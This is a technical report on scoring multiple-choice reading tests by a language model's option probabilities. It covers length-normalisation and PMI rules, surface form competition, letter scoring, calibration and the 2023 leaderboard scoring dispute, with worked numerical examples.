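# Scoring multiple-choice reading tests by a language model's option probabilities, and how far to trust those probabilities

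## What a probability-scored reading test is

A multiple-choice reading test gives a language model a passage, a question about it and a short list of possible answers. Evaluators commonly score the test using the probability the model assigns to each option, without having it write a reply. They take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and check it against the key. Many also use that probability as a measure of how confident the model is in its answer.

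An invented item shows the format:

> The ferry to Skerrin normally leaves at nine. On Tuesday fog closed the harbour until noon, and the captain then waited for the tide and sailed at two.
>
> When did the ferry leave on Tuesday?
>
> A. At nine
> B. At noon
> C. At two
> D. It did not leave

The right answer is C. The passage also mentions nine and noon, so the model has to connect the right time with the right event.

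### From tokens to option probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the model. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to 1. A chatbot produces its replies by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. A probability-scored test uses the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, without having it generate a reply.

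Suppose the evaluator feeds the model the ferry item, ending with the word "Answer:", and looks at the next-token probabilities. The model gives 0.06 to A, 0.12 to B, 0.54 to C and 0.03 to D. These add up to 0.75, a sum known as the option mass. The remaining 0.25 lies on tokens that are not permitted answers, such as "The" or a line break. To obtain option probabilities that sum to 1, the evaluator divides each figure by the option mass:

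*q<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>k</sub>*)

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original probability of option *i* and *k* is the number of options. The result is 0.08 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.72 for C and 0.04 for D. Rescaling never changes the order of the options, but it does hide the option mass. A model that put only 0.0072 on C, out of a total of 0.01 on the four letters, would also come out at 0.72.

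An option of several tokens needs one more step. The probability of the whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the model gives "At" a probability of 0.5, and "two" a probability of 0.4 once "At" is in place, then "At two" has a probability of 0.2. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so evaluation software adds logarithms instead. The log-probability of "At two" is −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more probable the text. In general, for an option *y* of *m* tokens following a prompt *x*,

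log *P*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) + log *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log *p*(*y<sub>m</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*m*−1</sub>)

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) formally describes this procedure, which adds up the log probabilities of each option's tokens and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Each extra token adds a negative term to the total, so evaluators often correct for length. Taking the exponential of each total turns it back into a probability, which can then be rescaled.

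Some systems compute option probabilities differently. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained a model specifically for the task. The model reads the passage and question with one option at a time and gives each option a score. The softmax function then turns the four scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities have the same form as before and raise the same questions about what they mean.

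### Choosing an answer and stating confidence

Option C is the model's answer because its probability, 0.72, is the largest of the four. The 0.72 is also the model's confidence in that answer, which can be tested by checking whether about 72% of all the answers it gives at about 0.72 are right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate in this way.

A model can choose answers well and still assign them inaccurate probabilities, because its choice depends only on which option has the highest probability. Squaring every option probability in the ferry example and rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises C from 0.72 to about 0.94. The model's answer and its accuracy over the whole test stay the same, but it now appears almost certain of C.

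Suppose two models pick the same option on each of 100 questions and get 70 right. One assigns 0.99 to every answer it picks. The other assigns 0.9 to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second model's probabilities would help someone decide which answers to check by hand. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) similarly argues that if two models are both right 90% of the time, the one that flags its errors is more useful.

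Calibrated probabilities do not always help identify wrong answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that reports 0.7 for every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be small. Liusie and colleagues trained a model that answered 85% of questions correctly on an enlarged set of English exam items, and its average confidence was 5% above its accuracy. They treated this as slight overconfidence and corrected for it. But their model was trained on about 100,000 questions of the same kind, and a general-purpose model has usually had no such training.

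A general-purpose model's calibration depends partly on its type of training. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and the further training makes their calibration worse even where it improves accuracy. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of calibration. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

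### The main datasets

This report uses four datasets as its main examples. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, taken from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions and options in their own words, so the right answer may not appear word for word in the passage. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that an annotator judged sufficient to answer it.

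*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares languages using 900 questions on 488 short passages. The questions were written in English, and human translators put them into the other languages, for a total of 122 language variants. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses medical research articles whose titles are questions. It removes the conclusion from each abstract and asks whether the rest supports "yes", "no" or "maybe". Two annotators labelled 1,000 of these questions by hand.

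| Dataset | Options | Average passage length | Accuracy without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 4 | 322 (unit not stated) | 25%, by guessing |
| BoolQ | 2 (yes, no) | 108 tokens | 62%, always "yes" |
| Belebele | 4 | 79 words in English | 25%, by guessing |
| PubMedQA | 3 (yes, no, maybe) | 239 (unit not stated) | 55%, always "yes" |

The last column helps in interpreting a score, since 60% is far above guessing on RACE but slightly below a constant "yes" on BoolQ. In PubMedQA, "maybe" is an answer about the medical evidence, so a model that puts 0.9 on "maybe" is confident that the study was inconclusive, not unsure what the study found. All four datasets use fairly short passages; QuALITY is a multiple-choice dataset with much longer ones.

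Other reading tests offer no options. In SQuAD, a widely used 2016 dataset built on Wikipedia articles, the system has to find the span of text in the article that answers the question. For the ferry passage, "two", "at two" and "sailed at two" would all be defensible. Lai and colleagues explain that such tests therefore measure word overlap between the system's answer and a reference answer. An evaluator could still compute the probability of any particular span, but there is no short, fixed list of alternatives to rescale it against, so nothing directly corresponds to the 0.72 in the ferry example.

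### Why evaluators score by probability, and what they need

Free-form answers are hard to mark because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of language model evaluation, and point out that the best tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. A fixed list of options avoids this problem. Scoring the options by probability also removes the need to parse replies, a step in which a correct answer may be marked wrong because its format is unexpected.

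The method also takes little computation. One run of the model over a prompt and an option gives the probability of every token in that option, so a four-option question takes at most four runs. If each option is a single token, such as an answer letter, one run is enough. The method also works on base models, which may continue a question with another question when generating text freely. Biderman and colleagues see this as a particular advantage for small or weak models, whose option probabilities can be informative even when the text they generate is poor.

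The main argument against probability scoring is that most people use language models by reading the text they generate. Scoring a generated answer is closer to that use, and a model's ranking of four options is weak evidence of whether it would have written any of them without being shown the options. Probability scoring is therefore better suited to comparing models under controlled conditions than to predicting what a chatbot user will see.

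Probability scoring also requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read the full distribution at every position. Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported that Anthropic's interface provided no log-probabilities and that OpenAI's limited them.

OpenAI's developer reference still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but their availability depends on the model. In its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before replying, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. An evaluator can therefore score some of the cheaper models in the family this way, but not Astra,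 the most capable model the guide covers.

Even a supported request may return too few probabilities. To compare four letters, the evaluator needs the probabilities of at least four tokens at the same position, and a letter missing from the returned list has no score. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got five alternatives from GPT-5.1 but server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when requesting two or more. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for twenty, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are only a few users' tests, and the faults may have been temporary, but they are a good reason to try a few items before planning a full run. A more lasting restriction is that OpenAI's option covers only the text the model generates. That can be enough to compare letters, but it doesn't give the probability of a complete answer the evaluator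 wrote if the model didn't generate it.

### The 2023 leaderboard dispute

Two evaluators can both score a test by probability and still report very different results. This became widely known in 2023 through the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the top model, had a much lower score on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. It has no reading passages, but the scoring works the same way.

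Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three pieces of software scored MMLU by different rules. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, checked whether the model would generate the correct letter, so a model whose most probable token was an unrelated word got no credit. The Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, produced the leaderboard's figures by comparing the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

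| Model | Original code: letters compared | HELM: letter generated | Harness: full answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under the Harness rule and fell behind Falcon-40B, which had trailed even the smaller LLaMA-30B under the other two rules. But Falcon-7B did better under the Harness rule, scoring ten points above chance when the code compared full answers and at chance when it compared letters. The original code and HELM gave similar results, perhaps because every prompt included five worked examples, which make a model less likely to answer with something other than a letter.

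The three programs also worded their prompts slightly differently, so the table cannot show how much of the gap came from the scoring rule. Biderman and colleagues later kept the MMLU prompt, with its lettered options, and changed only what they scored, from the letters to the answer texts. Mistral-7B dropped from 58.6% to 48.3%, while Falcon-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%. The 95% confidence intervals extended less than one point either side, but they reflect only the limited number of questions. They do not include the effect of changing the scoring rule, which was about ten points for Mistral-7B.

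EleutherAI's software has since adopted the original letter comparison for MMLU, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard. That made its scores comparable with one another and with those in Meta's paper. It did not establish that comparing letters is a better measure of what a model knows, and Hugging Face left that question open.

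## Scoring the full text of each option

In full-text scoring, often called the cloze format, the prompt contains the passage and the question but not the options. The evaluator appends each option to the prompt separately and computes the probability the model assigns to the option's full text. Base models are trained on this same task of predicting the text that comes next.

The options also differ in ways unrelated to the passage. In the ferry item, "It did not leave" has a lower total log-probability because it is longer than "At two". Some phrases are rarer than others, whatever the question. Evaluators use several rules to correct for these differences, and the choice of rule can change both the model's answer and its apparent confidence.

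### The four common rules

Let *L<sub>i</sub>* be the log-probability of option *i* after the passage and question, *m<sub>i</sub>* its number of tokens and *b<sub>i</sub>* its number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. Let *U<sub>i</sub>* be the log-probability of the same option after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", with no passage or question. EleutherAI describes four ways to turn these figures into a score:

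| Rule | Score of option *i* |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | *L<sub>i</sub>* |
| Per-token average | *L<sub>i</sub>* / *m<sub>i</sub>* |
| Per-byte average | *L<sub>i</sub>* / *b<sub>i</sub>* |
| Subtraction | *L<sub>i</sub>* − *U<sub>i</sub>* |

The plain sum is the simplest rule and the easiest to interpret, since it is the log-probability that the model would write exactly the option's text next, but it favours short options. The Evaluation Harness reports accuracy under this rule as "acc".

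The per-token average removes the automatic penalty for extra tokens, and OpenAI used it for most tasks in its 2020 evaluation of GPT-3. But the average depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models could give every text the same probability and still get different scores if one splits "Skerrin" into two tokens and the other into four. EleutherAI leaves this average out of the Harness for that reason.

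The per-byte average avoids the problem because an option has the same number of bytes for every model. The Harness reports it as "acc_norm". Many papers divide by characters instead, which is nearly the same in English, where most characters take one byte. A Hindi or Chinese character usually takes three. Dividing by characters instead of bytes rarely changes which option scores highest, since all the options in a question normally share a script, but it does change the rescaled probabilities.

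Subtraction measures how much the passage and question raise an option's probability. A long or rare option has a low probability with or without them, so the effects of length and rarity largely cancel out. The difference is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Computing it requires an extra run of the model for each option, and the result depends on the neutral prompt. OpenAI used subtraction for GPT-3 on RACE and on two sets of science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA. According to EleutherAI, the only reason OpenAI gave for treating these datasets differently was that subtraction improved performance.

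### One question, three different answers

Suppose a model produces these figures for a question with three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −6 | −9 | −8 |
| Tokens | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Bytes | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Log-probability without the question | −9 | −14 | −16 |

The next table gives each option's score, followed in brackets by the option probability that the softmax function produces from it.

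| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −6 (0.84) | −9 (0.04) | −8 (0.11) | Option 1 |
| Per-token average | −2.00 (0.27) | −1.50 (0.45) | −2.00 (0.27) | Option 2 |
| Per-byte average | −0.67 (0.28) | −0.30 (0.40) | −0.50 (0.33) | Option 2 |
| Subtraction | 3 (0.01) | 5 (0.05) | 8 (0.95) | Option 3 |

Option 1 has the highest plain sum partly because it is short. Option 2 is the least probable as a whole, but its individual tokens are fairly easy to predict, so it scores best on both averages. Option 3 is an unusual phrase, but the question makes it about 3,000 times (*e*<sup>8</sup>) as probable, a larger increase than for either other option. All these figures come from the same model, and none of them shows which answer is right.

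The winner's confidence also ranges from 0.40 to 0.95. Some of that range arises only because dividing by length shrinks the gap between the scores, which makes the probabilities more even. Suppose two options each have 5 tokens and 20 bytes, with log-probabilities of −6 and −9. The first option wins with an option probability of 0.95 under the plain sum, 0.65 under the per-token average and 0.54 under the per-byte average. The 0.54 here would not mean that the model is nearly undecided.

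*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results are true probabilities of the model only under the plain sum. In the three-option example, 0.84 then means that if the model wrote one of these three texts, it would write option 1 about 84% of the time. Under the other rules, the option probabilities are only scores that sum to 1.

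Such scores can still match accuracy better than the true probabilities do. *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, 2022) compared several scoring rules on commonsense, science and dialogue questions, mainly using GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Compared with the plain sum, the per-token average lowered the expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.21 on average, while accuracy fell by about half a point. Kumar suggests that correcting the length bias improved the calibration. Another possibility is that the plain sum gave overconfident probabilities and dividing by length evened them out, which would reduce the error even if the model's choices got no better.

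### When length correction goes too far

Averaging can replace a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. Kumar tested this by separating the questions whose right answer was the shortest option from those whose right answer was the longest. The table shows how many of each GPT-2 XL answered correctly in CommonsenseQA (five options per question) and SocialIQA (three).

| Questions | Plain sum | Per-token average | Guessing |
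|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, shortest option correct | 52% | 18% | 20% |
| CommonsenseQA, longest option correct | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| SocialIQA, shortest option correct | 69% | 11% | 33% |
| SocialIQA, longest option correct | 15% | 78% | 33% |

On SocialIQA, each rule did worse than guessing on a third of the questions, but overall accuracy was almost the same under both, at 40.5% and 41.4%. Comparing only overall accuracy would therefore miss how much the rule mattered. The over-correction probably happens because the later words of a long option are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they add little to the option's total but increase the number it is divided by.

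Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, also found that dividing by length frequently over-corrects and favours longer answers. Oostermeijer proposes an alternative called Bayesian accuracy, which gives each option an explicit prior (its weight before the evidence) based on its length, then uses the evidence to calculate the option's posterior probability. This removes linear length effects, which grow by a fixed amount with each unit of length.

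A simplified version, not Oostermeijer's exact formula, shows how such a correction differs from averaging. Suppose the prior weight of an answer grows by a factor of 1.65 with each token, which adds 0.5 per token to its log-probability. The three options in the example then score −4.5, −6 and −6. Option 1 still wins, but its option probability falls from 0.84 to 0.69. If the prior adds 1 per token, options 1 and 2 tie at 0.42. The evaluator has to state the strength of this correction, whereas averaging sets it implicitly. The correction also adds the same amount to options of equal length, so it doesn't shrink the gap between them.

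Bayesian accuracy needs no extra runs of the model, and in Oostermeijer's experiments it consistently showed less length bias than the plain sum or the length-normalised score, across benchmarks and numbers of worked examples in the prompt. But less length bias does not guarantee that options with a posterior probability of 0.7 will be right 70% of the time, and a prior on length cannot correct for an option that is short but oddly worded.

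The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that both subtraction and length normalisation helped when the right answer was the shorter one and hurt when it was the longer one. Kumar found the reverse for averaging. The average gains were small or negative. Evaluators can check for either bias by reporting accuracy separately for questions with short and long right answers, as Kumar did.

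### Competition between wordings

An option can also lose probability to other ways of saying the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" may score higher. The model's answer would then be marked wrong even though most of its probability was on a word for the right idea.

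Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition and argue that it makes models look less capable than they are. In the ferry item, "At two" competes for probability with "2 p.m.", "Two o'clock" and "In the afternoon". An option with few common alternatives, such as "It did not leave", might lose less probability.

They propose subtraction as a remedy, with a neutral prompt suited to the task. For the sentence "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". They found that probabilities after no prompt at all varied wildly, as the models had no training in producing isolated fragments. The argument for subtraction rests on an identity:

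log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*) = log *P*(*x* | *y*) − log *P*(*x*)

Here *x* is the question and *y* an option. Since *P*(*x*) is the same for every option, ranking the options by subtraction gives the same order as ranking them by how probable each one makes the question. The second ranking compares probabilities of the same text, so different wordings no longer compete for probability.

Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions that ask for the cause or effect of an event. They reversed each item, so that the model read one of the two options first, and they scored the text that had originally come before it. One example used two equally good reasons for a bar closing, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM". In the original order, GPT-3 gave the two reasons log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. In the reversed order, the text about the bar closing scored about −12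 after either reason.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the plain sum does worse than subtraction. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. If competition were lowering the plain sum's accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, accuracy rose for four, stayed the same for one and fell for three. The average gain was under one point, and with the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Subtraction on the original items reached 89.2% with that model. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed sentences may have been less natural, which could have hidden some of the benefit. Still, subtraction may be helping for reasons other than competition.

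### How much competition can matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition cannot have changed an answer. Suppose a model gives "Whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35. The option mass is 0.90, so all other texts share 0.10. Even if that 0.10 consisted entirely of other ways of saying "Puddle", adding it would only bring "Puddle" to 0.45, and "Whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, competition cannot change the answer if

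1 − *M* < *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>

where *M* is the option mass and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of the top two options before rescaling.

Full-text scoring rarely meets this condition. The three options in the worked example have probabilities of about 0.0025, 0.0001 and 0.0003, which add up to only 0.3%. The remaining probability is far more than it would take to change the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU with eight solved examples in the prompt. When the prompt showed the question without its options, GPT-3 met the condition on about 5% of items. Listing the options in the prompt while still scoring their full text raised this to 67%, and scoring letters raised it to 98%. Competition may have changed the answer to an item that fails the condition, but the failure does not show that it did.

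The condition assumes that no option is the beginning of another. If the ferry item offered both "At two" and "At two thirty", the probability of "At two" would include every text that starts with those words, so the evaluator would count some of the probability twice. Ending each option with a line break prevents this. Wiegreffe and colleagues found such overlaps in at most 24 of 1,140 MMLU questions, often between numbers.

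If competition were a major cause of errors, raising the option mass should make models more accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised it by listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples. Accuracy rose with it for two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. For two base models, the 30-billion-parameter OPT and curie, a smaller GPT-3, accuracy was highest when the option mass was lowest. The full-size GPT-3's accuracy changed little.

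The likely explanation is that the model gets the permitted wordings from the list of options and uses the question to choose among them. On average across models, showing the options without any question raised the option mass on MMLU from 0% to 67%, but raised accuracy only from 24% to 30%, not far above guessing. Adding the question raised the option mass by only 3 points but accuracy by 12.

These results show that a higher option mass is not in itself evidence of a better measurement. They don't show that surface form competition is harmless, because listing the options changes the task as well as the option mass, and a base model may simply handle the list poorly.

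### When subtraction helps

The benefit of subtraction depends heavily on the dataset. Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model without worked examples and got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Plain sum | Per-token average | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school | 55.7 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| RACE, high school | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| BoolQ | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
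| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On the two reading datasets, RACE and BoolQ, the rules' scores are within two points of each other. The choice of rule mattered more for a smaller GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, which scored 30.3% on the high-school part of RACE under the plain sum and 36.0% under subtraction. Rules with similar total scores can also choose different answers to individual questions, as they did on SocialIQA.

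On the other datasets, the best rule depends on how the options were written. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and an earlier language model wrote the wrong continuations. Many of these are strange even on their own, so the model can detect them without relating them to the preceding text, but subtraction removes that clue. ARC-Easy contains many stock phrases from school science, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that its right answers tend to be likely phrases in any context, which would favour the plain sum.

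Subtraction can also over-correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it penalises answers that fit many questions, because those answers have a high probability even without a particular question. In a reading test, "Yes" might lose points just because it is a common answer.

Kumar's answer-level calibration reduces this risk by subtracting only part of the neutral log-probability:

score = *L<sub>i</sub>* − *g* × *U<sub>i</sub>*

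Kumar sets the factor *g*, which lies between 0 and 1, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the real prompt with those after the neutral one. If the two distributions are identical, the question has not changed the model's predictions, so *g* is 1 and the rule subtracts the full amount. If they do not overlap at all, *g* is 0 and the rule becomes the plain sum. In the three-option example, a *g* of 0.5 gives scores of −1.5, −2 and 0. Option 3 scores highest, with an option probability of 0.74, and would do so at any *g* above about 0.29.

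With GPT-2 XL, full subtraction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 37% to 48%, but lowered it on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, from 71% to 60%. One version of the scaled rule reached 50% on CommonsenseQA and stayed at 71% on PIQA. On DREAM, a set of questions about short dialogues and the closest of Kumar's datasets to a reading test, both kinds of subtraction scored 53%, against 48% for the plain sum. The scaled rule also treated short and long answers more evenly. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 XL got 39% of the questions right when the shortest option was correct and 50% when the longest was.

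Kumar uses subtraction to remove preferences that a model has before it reads the question, not to deal with competing wordings. Cho, So and Lee (2025) share that concern in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, warning that the options can influence a model's choice more than its understanding of the question does. They propose a score based on how far the question shifts the probabilities.

Model type matters too. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that subtraction always improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the options, but generally reduced it for the two strongest models, both instruction-tuned. For base models, they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and using a correction such as subtraction. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend listing the options with letters and using no correction. All their models date from 2023 or earlier. They also had no matched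 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, so the difference could also reflect general ability.

### Trying several wordings of each option

A more direct way to handle competing wordings is to score several of them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ParaEval. Another language model writes up to five alternative wordings of every option, right and wrong. ParaEval then scores each option by the log-probability of its most probable wording and takes the highest-scoring option as the tested model's answer.

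To test whether wording distorts scores, they trained models that should know the same things, one set on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. At 1 billion parameters, the English model scored 2.7 points higher on MMLU under the plain sum, and ParaEval reduced the gap to 0.5 points. At 3 billion, it reduced the gap from 3.8 points to 0.5. They also compared two English models, one of which had learned from text translated into Spanish and back. ParaEval reduced that model's 2.3-point disadvantage on ARC-Easy to 0.1 points.

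The standard corrections did not remove the gap. In a separate comparison on ARC-Easy, the English model led the Spanish one by 5.3 points under the plain sum, 5.9 under the per-character average, 8.0 under the per-token average and 4.4 under subtraction. On tests that compare languages, such as Belebele, a difference of a few points between two languages could therefore come from how well the wording of the options matches the model's training text, even if its reading comprehension is equally good in both.

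Janeiro and colleagues also tried replacing only the right answer with its most probable paraphrase, which raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. Rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Wording therefore matters, but these figures overstate the error in an ordinary score. Choosing the most probable of several wordings for only some options favors those options, even if the model's probabilities are unrelated to which answer is right.

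The full method treats every option equally, and it has smaller effects on accuracy, which can rise or fall. The English model's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 34.4% on MMLU and fell from 44.4% to 41.3% on HellaSwag. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the original wrong options were sometimes easy to reject because they were badly phrased. If so, the ordinary score was too high in those cases, whereas Holtzman and colleagues had worried that scores were too low.

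The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all its distinct wordings, which is how Wiegreffe and colleagues define a score free of competition. The best wording's probability is close to that sum only when that wording is much more common than the rest. Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model recognises an answer in any form. Rescaled ParaEval scores therefore need the same caution as length averages when someone reads them as confidence.

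None of these experiments used passages. In a reading test, a paraphrase could happen to repeat words from the passage and become more probable for that reason alone. A loose paraphrase could also make a wrong option right. For example, rewording "At noon" as "After noon" would make it a true answer to the ferry question. Someone would need to check the paraphrases against the passage before using them.

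### What the OLMES standard prescribes

To make published scores comparable, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, set out a standard that fixes the rule for each of ten datasets, along with the prompt wording and five worked examples. They based it on tests of four rules with 15 base models:

| Prescribed rule | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | BoolQ, WinoGrande |
| Per-character average | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, SocialIQA |
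| Subtraction | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |

Subtraction takes extra computation, so it is reserved for datasets whose answers tend to contain unexpected words. The per-character average counts the space before the answer. On average, the prescribed rule came within about one point of the best rule for each model, and usually much closer.

BoolQ is the only one of the ten that is also among this report's four main datasets. Its answers, "yes" and "no", are single tokens, so Gu and colleagues see no need for a length correction. The per-character average did slightly better for some models, but only because it happens to favor "yes", the more common right answer in BoolQ. With the space included, "yes" has four characters and "no" has three, so if both have a log-probability of −1.2, "yes" scores −0.3 and "no" scores −0.4. The same reasoning supports the plain sum for PubMedQA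 if "yes", "no" and "maybe" are single tokens for the model under test.

OLMES also requires evaluators to run both full-text and letter scoring and report the better result for each model. Weak base models often score near chance when they have to answer with a letter, and that format has its own biases towards certain labels and positions. Strong models do much better with letters than with full text. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letter scoring and 69.0% with full-text scoring. In full-text scoring, a model that cannot see the other options has no sensible way to judge "None of the above".

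Reporting the better of two results slightly favours models whose two scores are close, because random error in either one can raise the reported result. It matters more for trusting the probabilities that Gu and colleagues chose their rules largely by accuracy and did not test whether the resulting option probabilities matched how often the models were right.

Qian and colleagues criticised that reliance on accuracy and judged the rules by other criteria, such as whether scores rise steadily during training and stand out from chance. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three larger ones, in four languages. The per-character average did best overall, though it won only 55% of comparisons for the small models. Subtraction separated the small models from chance better than the other rules did, but had no such advantage with the larger ones. Two complete test set-ups ranked six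 Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders. The set-ups differed in several ways, including whether the models answered with letters, so the length correction was only one possible cause.

OLMES prescribes no rule for RACE or Belebele, whose options are often phrases of different lengths. An evaluator who uses full-text scoring on them should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish the raw log-probabilities with the token and byte counts. Others can then calculate the plain sum and both averages without running the model again. To calculate the subtraction score, they also need each option's log-probability after the neutral prompt.

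## Scoring the answer letter

Letter scoring gave option C its probability of 0.72 in the ferry example. The prompt lists the options with their letters, and a single run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of each letter being the next token.

Each answer letter is one token, so the score doesn't penalise long options and the evaluator doesn't need to correct for length. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) list further advantages in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. Scoring the letter avoids penalising an option for unusual wording. If a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, for example, full-text scoring penalises the right answer for its archaic English. The model can also compare the options, because the prompt includes all of them.

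The passage should come before the question and options. In most language models, the representation of each token draws only on earlier tokens, so if the options come first, the model processes them without any information from the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) reports that putting the passage first raised accuracy by more than 14 points over the reverse order, across a wide range of models and datasets.

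### Linking a letter to its option

Letter scoring works only if the model connects each letter to its option, such as "C" to "At two". Robinson and colleagues call this ability symbol binding, and they found that some models largely lack it. In one of their examples, the options were (A) pizza, (B) lollipop and (C) French beans, and GPT-3 chose A. After they swapped pizza and French beans, GPT-3 still chose A, which now stood for French beans.

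One test of symbol binding presents each question to the model with its options in every possible order, which is 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most common choice. A model that picks "At two" in 18 of the 24 orders scores 75%. A model that always answers A scores 25%, the lowest possible score, because each option appears at A in six of the orders. A model that picks "At noon" every time scores 100%, whether or not that is the right answer.

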